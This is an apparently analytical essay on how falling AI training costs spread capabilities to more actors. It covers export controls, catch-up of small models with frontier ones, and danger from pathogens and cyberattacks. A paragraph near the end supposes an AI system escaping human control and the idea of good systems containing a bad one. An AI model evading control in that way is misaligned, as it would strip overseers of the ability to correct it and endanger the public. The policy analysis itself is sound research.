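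A builder also needs chips. Scharre estimates that strict and fully effective export controls would make training about ten times as expensive by 2027 for a country that had to rely on old chips. In the waiting-time formula, a tenfold penalty adds ln(10) ÷ ln(*g*) years. Without better hardware, the country would gain only from better algorithms, which Scharre puts at 2.7-fold a year, so the penalty adds 2.3 years. This agrees with his conclusion that the country could match models that were once at the frontier two to three years late. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year, the same penalty would add less than seven months.

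Barnett expects control over chips to become infeasible once one ordinary graphics card can train a dangerous model, and the formula can also be used to estimate roughly when that will happen. For a single H100 to complete the reference run in one year, algorithms would have to improve almost 8,000-fold. That would take about eight years at threefold a year, or a little over two years at 60-fold a year. It would take somewhat longer for a gaming card, which is several times slower than an H100.

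Most builders don't want to harm anyone, but if one publishes its model, other people can get the same capability by copying the file. Scharre argues that publication becomes more likely as more developers can afford to train a model. If each builder has an independent 5% chance of publishing, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will do so. With 100 builders, the chance is over 99%.

Many people don't need to build or copy a model. Chan, in an article for the Brookings Institution, points out that a non-state group can use frontier models for several hundred dollars. The developers of those models can at least refuse requests and close accounts. Users can also add abilities that the model lacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a system's capabilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power that runs it. Systems built on equally good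 models may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

### Absolute and relative danger

Counting the actors who can reach a fixed level of capability is enough only if that level is dangerous regardless of what other systems exist. We call such a danger absolute, and call a danger relative if it depends on how a system compares with those of rivals or defenders. Cheaper training lets more people afford a given capability (the access effect) and lets each budget buy a better model (the performance effect). These effects matter differently for absolute and relative dangers.

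Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. Suppose the budgets are $200 million, $2 million and $10,000, and that costs fall 4.5-fold a year. If the large investor reaches some capability today, the company reaches it in about three years and the individual in six and a half. All three then have the capability, which is the access effect. But the large investor can by then train with 20,000 times as much effective compute as the capability originally required, because the performance effect has kept the ratios between the three actors' effective compute the same.

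Leading developers have increased what they spend on a frontier training run 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*. A frontier model from a year earlier therefore cost 3.5 times less to train than the newest one. If that cost has since fallen another 4.5-fold, the older model now costs about 16 times less than the newest, or $63 million when the newest costs $1 billion. This fits the paper's remark that a determined state can always build last year's model.

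At the same rates, a developer with $2 million would be 2.3 years behind a frontier run costing $1 billion. Three years later, the frontier run would cost $43 billion and the developer would be 3.6 years behind. Frontier spending cannot keep growing this fast, since $43 billion is around Scharre's limit for private companies. If the leaders then held their spending steady, the lag would eventually settle at about 6.6 years.

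How much a lag in years matters for danger depends on how much capability improves in that time. An actor six years behind in reading handwritten digits is at no disadvantage, because that ability reached its ceiling long ago.

### Do small builders catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that models trained on small, fixed budgets will approach the performance of the best ones, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. They use a scaling law in which the loss is

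*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where *C* is effective compute in FLOP. Two developers start with $1,000, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP. Better hardware and algorithms increase the effective compute of both 3.9-fold a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After *t* years, the difference between their losses is

gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

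The gap between the leader and the small developer widens at first because the leader's loss falls faster. Then the leader nears the irreducible loss of 1.7 and has little left to gain, while the small developer continues to improve. The gap peaks after 3.3 years, or after about ten years under an older scaling law in which loss falls more slowly.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human-written text an ideal judge would need, on average, to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts it better. The last column shows the result of applying their formula to the gap.

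| Years | Leader's budget | Small developer's budget | Gap in loss | Tokens the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 | 30 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 | 220 |

The last budget is about as large as the world's yearly economic output, so the leader's spending would have to stop growing well before reaching it. Even with a gap of only 0.01, the judge could tell the models apart after reading a long paragraph, so a gap that small does not mean the models are practically the same.

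Evidence from real models supports convergence more strongly for people who run models than for people who train them. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, the gap between the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens to run and the best models at any price narrowed over time. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

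*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and two others, qualifies the argument. It proves that if a measure of performance has an upper limit, as an exam score does at 100%, the gap between the two developers shrinks to zero in the long run. The proof assumes that the measure never falls as effective compute rises and that both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

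If the measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log *C*, provided that it grows smoothly. In the example, the logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are about 1.37*t* and 2.64*t*, ignoring the starting amounts. The difference between these logarithms grows every year, so performance proportional to log *C* would leave a widening gap. Their ratio stays at 1.93, so taking the logarithm again gives a constant difference of 0.66, and performance proportional to log log *C* would leave a constant gap.

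Both kinds of measure can apply to the same ability. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps and fails if the model gets any step wrong. If the error rate per step is ε, the longest task the model completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. The table shows two developers whose models both improve, with the leader's improving faster.

| Developer and date | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
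|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer, early | 1% | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, early | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Small developer, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 steps |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | 69,300 steps |

The leader's advantage on the short task shrinks from almost nine percentage points to one, but its advantage in the length of task its model can complete grows from tenfold to a hundredfold. The choice of model would hardly matter to someone who needs only ten steps, but someone who needs 10,000 could use only the leader's model.

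Fogelson and colleagues give chess as an example of an ability whose value depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat a world champion, so a stronger program doesn't help someone who wants to defeat humans, though it still helps against another program.

Convergence also depends on whether costs keep falling. If the cost of the reference run stopped at $2 million, a builder with $10,000 would stop improving before reaching that level, however long they waited. Secret methods could have a similar effect, since the mathematical result assumes both developers share progress in algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues think secrecy would delay convergence but not prevent it, as long as some shared progress continued. The delay could be long, and the gap may widen considerably before it closes.

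### A pathogen and a cyber contest

The danger of a model that can help design a pathogen depends mostly on its absolute capability. Once a model gives enough help for someone to succeed, a better model elsewhere does not make that help less harmful. Fogelson and colleagues list guidance on biological weapons among the capabilities where most of the harm may come from crossing a threshold. Restrictions on chips delay the spread of such a capability but do not prevent it, unless its cost stops falling at a level above what would-be attackers can pay.

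The threshold may also be much cheaper to reach than the reference run suggests. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which would cost $200 at the reference run's price per FLOP. They suggest that specialised biological models could help with weapons development without needing much computation. If one such model were dangerous enough by itself, the cost of computation would already be no obstacle to building it.

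Better models could help defenders too, for example by speeding up the search for treatments. But Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not find a cure for a harmful agent designed with a weaker model. A defence also has to reach many people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. In this field, the number of builders above the threshold therefore matters more than how far ahead the leaders are.

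Turning a design into a physical object still takes equipment, materials and practical skill. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Sytsma argues that these inputs may remain scarce after the models become common, and that governments should use the time gained by restricting models to build such safeguards. In the earlier example with a $20,000 floor, if only one in 20 malicious builders could get what they needed, the expected number able to carry out an attack would fall from ten to 0.5.

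Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that a serious attempt to stop the spread of models that people could misuse would fail and would damage freedom. She prefers to make society more resilient. Falling costs support her claim that the attempt would fail, since enforcers would have to watch ever more people. But resilience takes time to build, and for an absolute danger even a delay of two or three years could be valuable.

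Losing control of an AI system could be another absolute danger. If one uncontrollable system were enough for a catastrophe, the outcome would depend on the most careless builder. Pilz and colleagues note that even if the leading developers recognised such a system and declined to use it, cheaper training would eventually let someone else create it. Fogelson and colleagues add that the spread of models could instead reduce the danger if many well-behaved systems together could contain a bad one.

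The contest between network attackers and defenders is closer to a relative danger, because an attacker's three-year-old model may find flaws that a newer model has already found and repaired. Genewein and colleagues exclude such contests from their forecast of cheap AI because each side may need frontier models and may respond to lower prices by using much more computation. Fogelson and colleagues also suggest that there may be no useful upper limit on an attack's speed, its number of targets or its ability to adapt to defenders. Where that is true, a lead in computation can provide lasting protection.

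Defensive AI protects only those who use it. A hospital that never updates its software keeps the same vulnerabilities, and once a cheap model can exploit them, better models elsewhere do not help the hospital. The danger to such targets depends on attackers' absolute capability rather than their capability relative to the best defensive AI. Defensive AI may also need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which Pilz and colleagues note would create its own risks.

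Even where defenders stay ahead, the number of attackers matters. Rating systems for games such as chess often assign each player a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Suppose attacks follow the same rule. If the defender is 99 times as strong as the attacker, each attack has a 1% chance of success, and 10,000 independent attacks would succeed about 100 times. If cheaper models raised the number of attacks to a million, defenders would have to be about 10,000 times as strong as attackers to keep successes at 100.
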